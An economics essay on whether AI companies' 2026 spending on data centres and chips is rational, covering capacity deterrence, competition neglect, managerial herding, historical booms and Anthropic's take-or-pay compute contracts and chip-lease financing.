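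In *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, Gilbert and Lieberman studied 24 chemical products and found that one firm's investment made its rivals less likely to expand, but only temporarily. Large firms mostly kept their market shares instead of making lasting gains. A company that overbuilds might therefore delay its rivals' expansion by a few years, which would be worth much less than the permanent exclusion in Dixit's example.

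The best-known case for deterrence is the chemical company Du Pont, which had a cheaper process than its competitors for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, from the University of Ferrara, summarises a 1984 article by Pankaj Ghemawat on Du Pont's plans. In 1972 the company decided to build enough capacity, including a large new plant at DeLisle, Mississippi, to serve all the growth in demand. It aimed to raise its market share from 30% in 1970 to 65% in 1985.

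By 1975 demand was growing more slowly than Du Pont had expected, much of its capacity was idle, and environmental rules had done less damage to its rivals than it had hoped. An internal team compared a cautious plan with two versions of the growth plan:

| Plan | Du Pont's share in 1985 | Rivals' expansion, 1975–81 | Du Pont's discounted cash flow, 1975–84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postpone DeLisle | 43% | 160,000 tons | $14 million |
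| Open DeLisle in 1978 | under 55% | 110,000 tons | $53 million |
| Open DeLisle in 1979 | 55% | 50,000 tons | $73 million |

Du Pont's planners clearly expected its expansion to discourage others and to make long-run prices about 3% higher. But a company with lower costs has good reason to expand anyway, so Ghemawat tried to separate the two motives by removing the higher prices from the growth plan. If Du Pont required a yearly return between 13.2% and 19.6%, it would have preferred growth only because of those higher prices. Below 13.2%, its cost advantage was reason enough. According to the Ferrara slides, a rate within that range was very likely, because top-rated corporate bonds yielded 7.3–8.8% at the time. That makes deterrence a plausible motive, but if Du Pont required only 12%, its cheaper process alone would have justified growth.

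Rosenbaum, in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, agrees that the low-cost producer could have expanded enough to keep prices low enough to stop its rivals from growing. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because Du Pont believed there was room for only one additional efficient plant, and the market was growing slowly. By contrast, the three big cloud providers' combined sales have grown by more than half in a year, which leaves room for many new data centres.

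Dow Chemical used idle capacity to protect its near-monopoly of American magnesium in the 1960s, according to *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000). The US government had built 13 magnesium plants during the Second World War. Dow, the only bidder, bought the best one and left it closed for four years. When other firms announced plans to enter the market, Dow publicised its spare capacity and promised aluminium makers a six-year series of price cuts. It kept the price for other buyers just below a small plant's production cost. Dow's tactics appear to have worked, since it was again the only American producer by the early 1970s. But the government had paid for most of this capacity during the war, and Dow never built idle capacity when it had to pay the full price.

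Hyperscalers pay full price for nearly everything they install, so Dow's example is much better evidence that leftover capacity can deter rivals than that a new $200 billion budget can.

### Can chips deter anyone?

Once the owner has paid for the chips, the low running costs of compute help deter rivals. But the chips age quickly, which limits how long the deterrence lasts.

In the earlier example, the incumbent has 40 units. If all capacity wears out after one generation of chips, an entrant earns 100 in the first generation, just enough to cover its entry cost. Both firms must then buy chips again at the full cost of 60 a unit. If they choose how much to build at the same time, each builds 20 units and earns 400. No credible amount of capacity will therefore stop an entrant that can look one generation ahead.

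Cloud companies replace their chips gradually, so they always have some that are already paid for. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, thinks this gives incumbents a lasting advantage. The speed at which chips can read data from memory usually limits how fast a language model writes text, so Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read. In 2026, a newcomer that buys the latest chips pays about 17.4 cents per petabyte in total. An incumbent with paid-off Nvidia H100s, which are several years old, pays only 5.4 cents for power and operations.

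The incumbent has a cost advantage of 3.2 to 1. Matsuoka estimates that it will shrink to 1.9 to 1 in 2027, then widen to 3 or 4 to 1 by the end of the decade as more chips are paid off. An incumbent that sets its price between its own cost and the newcomer's makes money, while a newcomer that matches the price loses it. The newcomer would have to operate at a loss for a whole generation of chips before it could join the incumbents.

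The comparison matters only if the old chips can serve most of the market. The hyperscalers spent about a third as much in 2024 as in 2026, and chips from 2024 and earlier can't meet today's demand. As long as customers also need new chips, the price has to cover the cost of buying them, and incumbents have to buy them too. Incumbents then earn large profits on their paid-off chips, but newcomers aren't forced to sell at a loss. Matsuoka's argument becomes much stronger in a glut, when old chips could set the price.

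Old chips are also poorly suited to some work. A large open model that runs on three of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips needs about ten H100s. Old chips use scarce electricity too. Matsuoka calculates that the coming Rubin chips deliver about 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per watt as H100s, and that once memory prices return to normal, replacing H100s with Rubins pays whenever the market price is above about 11 cents per petabyte. That is barely more than the full cost of running the Rubins. So if prices are high enough to attract newcomers, an incumbent that is short of power would do better to replace its old chips than to keep them to deter rivals.

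Entry costs may be moving out of the range where overbuilding deters rivals. Matsuoka expects the cost of training a frontier model to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous generation by building on open models falls to about $5 million. At the frontier, the price of a training run may keep most newcomers out even without excess capacity (entry costs are heading above 225 in Dixit's terms). For slightly older models, entry may become so cheap that no amount of capacity could prevent it (entry costs are heading below 44).

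The clearest evidence against ordinary deterrence is that customers are still waiting for capacity. In Dixit's model, the incumbent keeps newcomers out by serving the customers they would need, at a lower price than a monopolist with no threat of entry would charge. Microsoft still can't meet demand, and Google Cloud made an operating profit of about 36% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Unmet demand and high margins attract newcomers. The hyperscalers don't yet have enough capacity to deter rivals, though they may hope to have it later.

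### Buying up what rivals need

A company can also exclude a rival by buying up the sites or inputs the rival needs to build. It doesn't have to threaten to cut prices, because the rival can't build without them.

Suppose the entrant in Dixit's example needs the last site with a large power connection. It would earn 125 after entering, so it would pay up to 125 for the site. The incumbent would pay up to 450, because letting the entrant in would reduce its profit from 900 to 450. In an auction, the incumbent would win at a price just above 125, even if it planned to leave the site empty.

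At an entry cost of 100, buying the site costs slightly more than building ten extra units of capacity. But it also works when entry costs only 25, and no credible amount of capacity would keep the entrant out. The entrant would then bid up to 200 for the site, and an incumbent that outbid it would be left with 700 instead of 450.

Avenel and Christin (2011), in *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, show that something similar can happen when two firms share a supplier with limited capacity. One firm may buy more than it would from an unconstrained supplier, purely to exclude the other from the market. In some cases it buys more than it can use and disposes of the rest.

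This strategy soon becomes expensive if the input isn't scarce. At 125 each, the incumbent could justify buying three sites to keep the entrant out, but a fourth would bring the total to 500, more than the 450 it would lose by sharing the market. The strategy is also harder for a group of incumbents than for a monopolist. If three cloud providers shared the loss equally, each would lose 150. One of them might buy a single site, but none would buy two, and each would prefer that another paid.

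David Cahn applied both kinds of deterrence to AI in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. Cahn asks the reader to imagine controlling the only AI company in the world, knowing for certain that AI will be as important as the internet. Such a company would take its time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how new cooling systems performed, and choosing the best places for power stations and data centres. Belief in AI alone therefore does not explain the pace of construction.

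Cahn attributed the spending to competition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were defending a cloud market then worth $250 billion a year, and whenever one of them spent more, the others had a reason to follow. Scarcity added to the pressure, because a company that didn't secure land, power and workers might lose them to a rival. Smaller companies had even more reason to hurry, since the giants might also buy all the generators and cooling equipment. Cahn also suggested that the giants might be overbuilding as a defence, which "may be perfectly rational" if only companies that can survive big write-offs can afford to take part.

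The point about speed is good and agrees with the models in which rivalry mainly changes the timing of investment. The argument for overbuilding is weaker, because Cahn also thinks data centres date quickly, and a site that can't train the next model won't deter a rival planning to train it. He reports that some industry experts expect no company ever to train two frontier models in the same data centre, since its chips will be out of date by the second.

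Shortages have worsened since Cahn wrote. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that new factories will make little difference before 2027 or 2028. The head of SK hynix, a chip manufacturer, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Power is also short, as the long wait for gas turbines shows. A newcomer now pays far more for chips than incumbents paid for the ones they already own.

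None of this proves that any company is buying to exclude others. A company that buys memory for its own servers also raises the price for everyone, including itself on each new order. Stockpiling chips or leaving powered sites empty while rivals went without would be better evidence. Microsoft has customers waiting, so it has a strong reason to use whatever capacity it can get.

Smaller companies haven't run out of chances either, though Cahn feared they would. Anthropic was able to sign its $900 billion of commitments, and Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme could take up to 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of memory chip. Much of the labs' compute comes from companies that might have wanted to keep them out. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has leased an entire data centre to Anthropic. These deals are hard to reconcile with a plan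 to exclude rival labs. They better fit a plan to exclude rival clouds, since a lab that signs a long contract with Amazon has less need for other companies' data centres.

Cahn thought the cloud giants could justify each round of spending because they had plenty of money. That was a fair description in 2024, but Amazon and Alphabet no longer cover their capex from their own operations. A large balance sheet also keeps newcomers out only if they can't raise similar sums, and Anthropic's $131 billion of cash suggests that some can.

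## The case that the spending is a mistake

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for chips that don't pay for themselves, which is that the companies have misjudged. Their best argument is that even if AI lives up to expectations and demand for it grows enormously, the companies can still lose money if they build more than customers will pay for. Economists have described several ways this can happen. Each fits some of the companies better than others, and some don't require anyone to be foolish.

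### Forgetting that rivals are building too

When freight rates are high, the owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes like grain and coal, pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that high earnings tend to be followed by low returns on these purchases. Greenwood and Hanson think owners make two errors. Owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does, and they partly ignore that competitors see the same freight rates and are ordering ships too, which economists call competition neglect. When Greenwood and Hanson estimated their model, modest errors were enough to produce very large swings in prices and investment.

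A made-up example shows how competition neglect causes losses. As in Dixit's game, the price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs 60 to build and run. Four companies choose at the same time how much to build. If each correctly predicts the others' output, each builds 12 units, the price is 72, and each makes a profit of 144. If each instead expects its rivals to build half as much as they actually will, each builds about 17 units, expecting a price of 77 and a profit of 294. Because all four do this, the price is 51 and each loses 147.

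Nobody in this example is wrong about demand. Better market research wouldn't have helped, and neither would a better AI model.

The damage depends on how many companies are building. The table shows how much of its rivals' building each company must foresee for the industry to break even.

| Number of companies | Share of rivals' building each must foresee |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | none |
| 4 | 67% |
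| 9 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

This agrees with what Hoberg and Phillips found across American industries. In competitive industries, booms in valuations and investment tended to end in busts, apparently because firms and investors didn't fully allow for the effect of competition on future cash flows. In concentrated industries the pattern was weak and mostly insignificant.

Four hyperscalers make a fairly concentrated industry, which counts against the sceptics. But many other companies are building too, including Oracle and the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power built for AI. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that companies other than the hyperscalers are doing nearly half of the construction, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. With that many builders, a fairly small error would cause losses.

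A company that neglects its rivals also underestimates its costs, because those rivals are bidding for the same memory chips and turbines. According to 李, a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity cost about $40 billion in 2024 and now costs more than $60 billion.

Shipowners over-ordered even though they could look up how many ships the world's yards had on order, so hyperscalers' quarterly announcements of their spending plans may not prevent overbuilding either. A more important difference between ships and servers is how long they last. A ship sails for 20 years or longer, so a glut of ships can last a very long time. If everyone stopped buying AI servers, roughly a sixth of them would reach the end of their accounting lives each year, and growing demand would absorb the rest fairly soon. A glut of compute would probably be shorter, though a server's owner would also have fewer good years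 left in which to recover.

### Managers who would rather build

A manager may also build against the shareholders' interests. One reason, described in David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), is that copying other managers protects a manager's reputation. Shareholders can't directly observe a manager's judgement. Good managers tend to agree because they have all noticed something true about the market, while bad managers' opinions are closer to random. A manager who does what the others do therefore looks competent, and if the investment fails, the whole industry shares the blame.

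Suppose a chief executive privately thinks a data centre has only a 40% chance of paying off, which is too low to justify the cost, but every rival is building. Building puts the chief executive's job at almost no risk, because the board would see a failure as a mistake that everyone made. If the company stays out, there is a 40% chance that the project would have paid off and that the chief executive would lose the job because only their company missed it.

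Companies can also copy one another without any career worries, simply because they think the others know something. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who each have different, partial information about a new technology and watch what the others invest. If their first impressions are too optimistic, they invest heavily, and each takes the others' investment as a sign that the technology is good. The boom ends in a bust when the technology turns out to be unproductive, so the model is a poor fit if AI keeps getting more useful.

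Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers whose business produces more cash than it has good projects for may spend the surplus on bad ones instead of returning it to shareholders. Their motive is that running a larger company brings more power and usually more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry of the late 1970s, which kept exploring heavily although buying reserves by taking over other oil companies would often have been cheaper. He cited a study by McConnell and Muscarella which found that share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration, but tended to rise when ordinary industrial companies announced more investment.

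Something similar happened to two hyperscalers in October 2026. Meta's shares fell 15.2% over the month as investors reacted badly to its plans for faster spending in 2027, and Alphabet's fell 12.6% in one day after it reported negative free cash flow, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). Jensen's theory would predict this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because technology shares fell generally that month and investors may have been reacting to bad news about profits. Investors can also be wrong about which projects are good.

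Jensen thought debt would keep managers from wasting surplus cash, since a company that has to pay lenders has less money to waste, and one that has to raise new money must persuade somebody that the project is worth it. Until 2025 the hyperscalers had almost ideal conditions for empire-building, but they have much less freedom now that several of them spend more than they earn. If managers had been wasting surplus cash, their spending should slow as the surplus disappears, but Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend more in 2027.

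Founders can resist this pressure for longer than other managers. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and so do Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, so other shareholders can sell but can't replace the board. Scharfstein and Stein's theory therefore fits Meta badly, since Zuckerberg doesn't have to worry about being dismissed. If these companies are making mistakes, the more likely cause is empire-building at Meta and following the crowd at Microsoft and Amazon, whose boards can dismiss the chief executive.

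### Investors who fear being left behind

Overinvestment doesn't require bad managers. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) built a model in which rational people who dislike risk put so much into a risky technology that its expected return can be negative. These people do it because they care how rich they are compared with everyone else. They care because some things they will want in the future are scarce and will go to whoever is richest, not because they are envious.

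Suppose an AI investment costs 10 and has a 30% chance of paying 30. It pays 9 on average, so it loses 1. But suppose that if it pays off, everyone who invested becomes rich and bids up the price of houses by 20. Someone who didn't invest has as much money as before but can no longer afford a house. Investing protects against that, and an average loss of 1 may be a reasonable price for the protection. The more people invest, the more house prices would rise if the investment paid off, and the more everyone else needs the protection.

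In this model, overinvestment increases with the risk of the technology, which would help explain why investors have put so much money into something as unpredictable as AI. In McDonald and Siegel's model, by contrast, more uncertainty makes a firm wait.

The model is about investors, so it explains a company's spending only through the cost of capital. If investors will accept a poor return to avoid being left behind, a company can raise money cheaply, and projects that would otherwise fail the NPV test will pass it. Neither the company nor any individual investor is making a mistake, but on average the money earns less than a normal return.

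This was more plausible a year ago. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. CoreWeave and similar companies now pay close to 15% on unsecured bonds. At 15%, a server that costs 100 and lasts six years has to bring in about 26 a year after running costs, compared with 23 at 10%. Lenders who demand 15% don't seem very afraid of missing out, though shareholders, who gain much more from a boom, might still be.

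### What railways and fibre show

A technology can transform the economy and still lose its investors a lot of money. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, make this point about the internet companies of the late 1990s. Search, online shopping and cloud computing became central to the economy, but investors had paid far more for many of the companies' shares than they were worth.

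British railways followed the same pattern in the 1840s. Companies built about 6,000 miles of line that Parliament had authorised between 1844 and 1846, more than half the length of today's network. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is closer to AI, because its builders were counting on very fast growth. Executives at the telephone company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. That is still very fast, but a company that built for two years of growth at the rate WorldCom claimed would have had about 40 times the capacity it needed. Equipment makers also found ways to send far more data through each fibre. WorldCom and its competitor Global Crossing both went bankrupt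 in 2002, and the following year a Singaporean company bought more than 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million.

Google Cloud's revenue has also roughly doubled in a year. The fibre companies' experience shows that such growth isn't enough to make the spending safe, because the return depends on how growth compares with what the builders planned for. Amodei describes the same problem in his example of a lab that plans for tenfold growth and gets fivefold.

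Buyers of bankrupt networks often made money. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and brings in 6 a year for 30 years. At a 10% cost of capital it is worth about 57, so the builder loses 43. A second owner who buys it for 40 makes a good profit. Customers also gain, because the cables stay in the ground and communication becomes cheap.

AI chips, which take most of the money, would leave much less behind. If demand arrives three years late, a server that lasts six years has lost half its life, while a network that lasts 30 has lost a tenth. The boom is also larger as a share of American GDP. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6%, compared with peaks of 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms.

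The comparison favours the AI companies in one important respect. In 2001 most of the new fibre carried no traffic, whereas most companies that rent out AI chips today can't meet demand.

### The forecast cuts of late 2026

Analysts had repeatedly raised their forecasts of AI spending since 2023, but in the autumn of 2026 several became more cautious. JPMorgan's private bank noted that three large cloud companies had spent less than expected in the third quarter, and that forecasts for the next twelve months had risen by the smallest amount since late 2023, according to 阿尔法工场's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026). SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg Intelligence then cut their forecasts sharply.

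| Forecaster | Forecast | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis, November | World spending on AI chips in 2027 | down 19%, to $627 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, November | World spending on AI chips in 2029 | down 41%, to $796 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Neoclouds' capex to 2030 | down about 40%, to $755 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Microsoft's data centre spending | down 11% |
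| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Amazon's spending | down 2% |

Bloomberg Intelligence expects combined capex at neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40% in 2027 but only 7–9% in 2028 (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). The chief economist of the investment company Apollo said that growth in the hyperscalers' AI spending may already have peaked (中财网, 2026, *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压*).

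These cuts may not help the sceptics much, because Bloomberg Intelligence mostly blamed expensive credit, slow permits and construction delays, none of which means that customers want less compute. A company that has already built its data centre benefits if its competitors can't finance theirs, because rents stay high. In the example with four companies, a bank that refused to lend any of them enough for more than 12 units would have prevented their mistake.

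The SemiAnalysis forecast cuts are worse news for the builders. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes them partly to frontier labs adding new revenue more slowly, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) explains that most of the reduction comes from lower expected chip prices, and much less from lower volume. If chips will soon be much cheaper, companies that buy them at 2026 prices would probably do better to wait.

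Forecasters disagree about how fast the spending will grow. In October the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth at nine large cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would bring the total to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In July the bank UBS had predicted growth of only 25% among the hyperscalers, as Read reported in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The two forecasts don't cover the same set of companies, but they are still too far apart to help much in judging whether the spending is a mistake.

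Present demand is much easier to observe, and it is very strong. CoreWeave told investors in November that it was largely sold out through 2027, and rental prices for its older chips had risen 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, argues that this demand is compatible with smaller spending forecasts, because companies can be short of compute today and still build less later than analysts had expected.

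Some chips stand idle, mostly for lack of power. Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in, and the delayed 5.8 gigawatts suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. A server loses about 4% of what it cost if it waits two months for electricity and about 23% if it waits a year. A company that orders chips too long before the site is ready has clearly made a scheduling mistake, but that doesn't show that the finished data centre will be unprofitable.

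There is no glut of compute today, and anyone who predicted one for 2026 was wrong. But the competition-neglect argument is consistent with this evidence, because shipowners also order too many ships when every ship is busy and used ships are expensive. High rents for four-year-old chips would similarly encourage companies to all build at the same time, and most of the data centres they have ordered haven't opened yet. The argument can be better tested in 2028, when the data centres that companies are ordering now are open.

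### How much the case depends on weak AI

By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sceptics can no longer assume that progress has stopped, and the forecast that AI will stay mediocre, which some of them rely on, looks bad. Models are still less dependable at open-ended work, where nobody can easily check the answer.

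Doubts that revenue will keep up are more reasonable. OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stagnated in the autumn despite very fast technical progress, while Anthropic's revenue rose rapidly. Customers may be slow to adopt better models, as Amodei fears, and rivals may catch up quickly and push prices down.

The most detailed sceptical forecast comes from the research firm Gartner, which expects companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion by 2030. Dina (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure spending* that the companies would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover this spending and earn a 12% return, while Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. It concludes that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending is at risk of being written down.

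Gartner expects AI revenue to grow very fast and still finds that the builders lose money. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn. If theirs were the only AI revenue, it would have to nearly double every year to total $3.6 trillion over 2027–2030, and multiply by about 2.5 every year to total $8.5 trillion. A wider measure of today's AI revenue would make both growth rates lower.

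The calculation is harsh in one way, because a data centre that opens in 2030 can't have paid for itself by the end of that year. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. But it also expects less than half of AI revenue to reach companies that own a lot of infrastructure, which makes the gap larger. Will Sommer, one of the analysts, said of the companies, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." This is another example of competition neglect, and better AI wouldn't solve the problem unless it increased total revenue much faster than Gartner expects.

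### Can the other theories excuse anything?

Sceptics also complain that real options and preemption can justify any decision after the fact. A company can explain building as buying a growth option or forestalling a rival, and holding off as preserving the option value of waiting. If the data centre loses money, the company can say that the option didn't pay off.

Wang and Chen describe a similar difficulty in judging share prices, drawing on the economist Eugene Fama. Any test of whether a price is rational also tests the analyst's idea of a rational price. An AI company's shares may look expensive because investors are irrational or because the analyst has left out a valuable growth option, and the analyst can't tell which from the price alone.

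The complaint is fair when someone names an option without saying what right it gives the company, what it costs to exercise, and why the company couldn't get that right later. But the models themselves rule out quite a lot.

A company that buys options has to be willing not to use them. The options explanation would therefore be hard to defend if rents fell below the full cost of a new server for a year and the company kept ordering chips at the same pace. It would also be hard to defend if the company signed contracts it couldn't leave when it could have bought in stages at little extra cost. The large share of spending that goes to chips already counts against it as the main explanation.

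Preemption can explain spending only up to the point where a company expects to break even. Evidence that a company expected to lose money on its own forecasts would therefore rule it out, unless the company had existing profits to protect. Neoclouds have few, so that exception doesn't apply to them. Preemption would also look doubtful if a company kept speeding up its spending after its rivals had clearly cut back, or if companies that ran short of compute lost hardly any customers. Azure has kept growing fast while Microsoft was short of capacity, which is some evidence that shortages are less damaging than the rivalry explanation assumes.

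The same standard should apply to the sceptics, who can explain any loss as a mistake and any profit as luck. Competition neglect implies that chips bought at the height of a boom will together earn less than their cost of capital. The sceptics are wrong about servers bought in 2026 if those servers earn more than about 23 a year for every 100 spent, after running costs and over six years. The early signs from older chips favour the builders. According to the television host Jim Cramer, CoreWeave's chief executive said that chips the company bought four years ago will earn more from next year than in any year so far.

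## Whether the spending can be undone, and who bears the loss

The options explanation requires companies to be able to stop spending when the news is bad. But a data centre can't be undone once it is built, so a company that abandons one leaves the loss with a landlord, a lender or a supplier. The right to leave a contract is an option that one party grants another, and the contracts show who holds each option and who granted it.

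Anthropic's contracts are especially informative because it rents nearly all its compute and has had to describe the terms to investors. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

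### What Anthropic has to pay

Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud commitments, or up to about $750 billion with chip leases, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26. The company left its own total blank in that version and gave the $900.9 billion figure in a November amendment. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

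Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are take-or-pay, meaning it owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The table combines the terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
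| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | mid-2033 | if Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Kahn's $475 billion figure counts the SpaceX contracts in full, so it is more than Anthropic is obliged to pay. Anthropic can exit the Microsoft contract if delivery is late, but not because demand is weak.

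Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. Kahn reports that at the end of June they had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, about 15% of its compute bill for the year starting in October. Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable contracts for several years, in effect paying them to give up the option to leave.

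Anthropic's commitments are still much safer than the trillion-dollar order in Amodei's example. They average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October 2026, so it has to rise by about 45% and stay at that level to cover the compute already under contract. It also has to cover staff, other costs and any compute that Anthropic orders later.

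Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. In the newsvendor formula, $F(K^*)$ is then about 10%, so Anthropic acts as if a unit of idle capacity costs it about nine times as much as a unit of shortage. Pichai's remark about the risk of underinvesting implies that shortage costs Alphabet more than idle capacity does. Both positions can be sensible, because idle capacity is much more dangerous for Anthropic than for Alphabet.

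A company that orders only enough compute for weak demand will often run short. It can then buy more under short-term commitments, but at a higher price when compute is scarce. Anthropic ran short, and in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute this way, about half its compute bill. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, although a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations also contributed.

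### An exit that both sides can use

The contract with SpaceX looked very flexible at first. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). The final prospectus added that neither party could give notice during the first three months. The contract would be worth about $45 billion over its full term, but it guaranteed SpaceX at most six months' rent, or $7.5 billion.

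The two companies have since enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October terms. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May. If Anthropic left then, it would owe roughly $12–19 billion from December until its exit and could avoid most of the $120.5 billion.

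Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. An exit right is worth less to a tenant if the landlord can use it too. Suppose a year of compute rents for 100 under the contract, and market rent next year is equally likely to be 150 or 50. The table shows what the tenant would pay for the same compute.

| Who can leave | Market rent rises to 150 | Market rent falls to 50 | Average |
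| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the tenant | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Either side | 150 | 50 | 100 |

When either side can leave, the tenant pays the market rent, and being able to leave saves it nothing on average. Leaving does save money when demand is weak, which matters a lot to a company that fears bankruptcy. But when the tenant has the most customers, it either pays more or loses the capacity. SpaceX, which trains its own models, could also take the chips back for its own use.

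This contract probably accounts for most of Anthropic's expensive short-term compute. SpaceX reported about $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is almost exactly the amount Anthropic reported spending on short-term commitments.

If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX is left with the chips. SpaceX told American regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute is so scarce. That is plausible for now, but a tenant is most likely to leave when compute is no longer scarce. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. Together the two tenants will soon be paying about $4 billion a month, compared with SpaceX's average total revenue of $4.9 billion a month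 in the third quarter.

### Lending against Anthropic's promise to pay

Anthropic also leases chips through a $34.5 billion financing deal, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail. The chips are TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and their supplier, Broadcom, stands behind most of the debt. The deal works like this:

1. Investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs lend to a company created only for this transaction.
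2. That company buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go to the investors in order of priority.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Building in stages can make an irreversible project safer, but these stages depend on delivery rather than on news about demand. They mainly protect the lenders, who never lend much ahead of the arrival of equipment they could seize.

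The debt has three classes of notes. The A1 notes ($6 billion) pay one percentage point more than US government bonds, the A2 notes ($24 billion) pay 5.75%, and the B notes ($4.5 billion) pay 8.5%. Broadcom covers shortfalls on the A notes up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors get no such support and receive their money only after the A investors.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted just after the lenders had released everything and before it had repaid any of the debt. The losses would depend on what the used equipment sold for:

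| Sale price | Broadcom pays | B investors lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $31 billion | nothing | $3.5 billion |
| $24 billion | $6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $17 billion | $13 billion | $4.5 billion |

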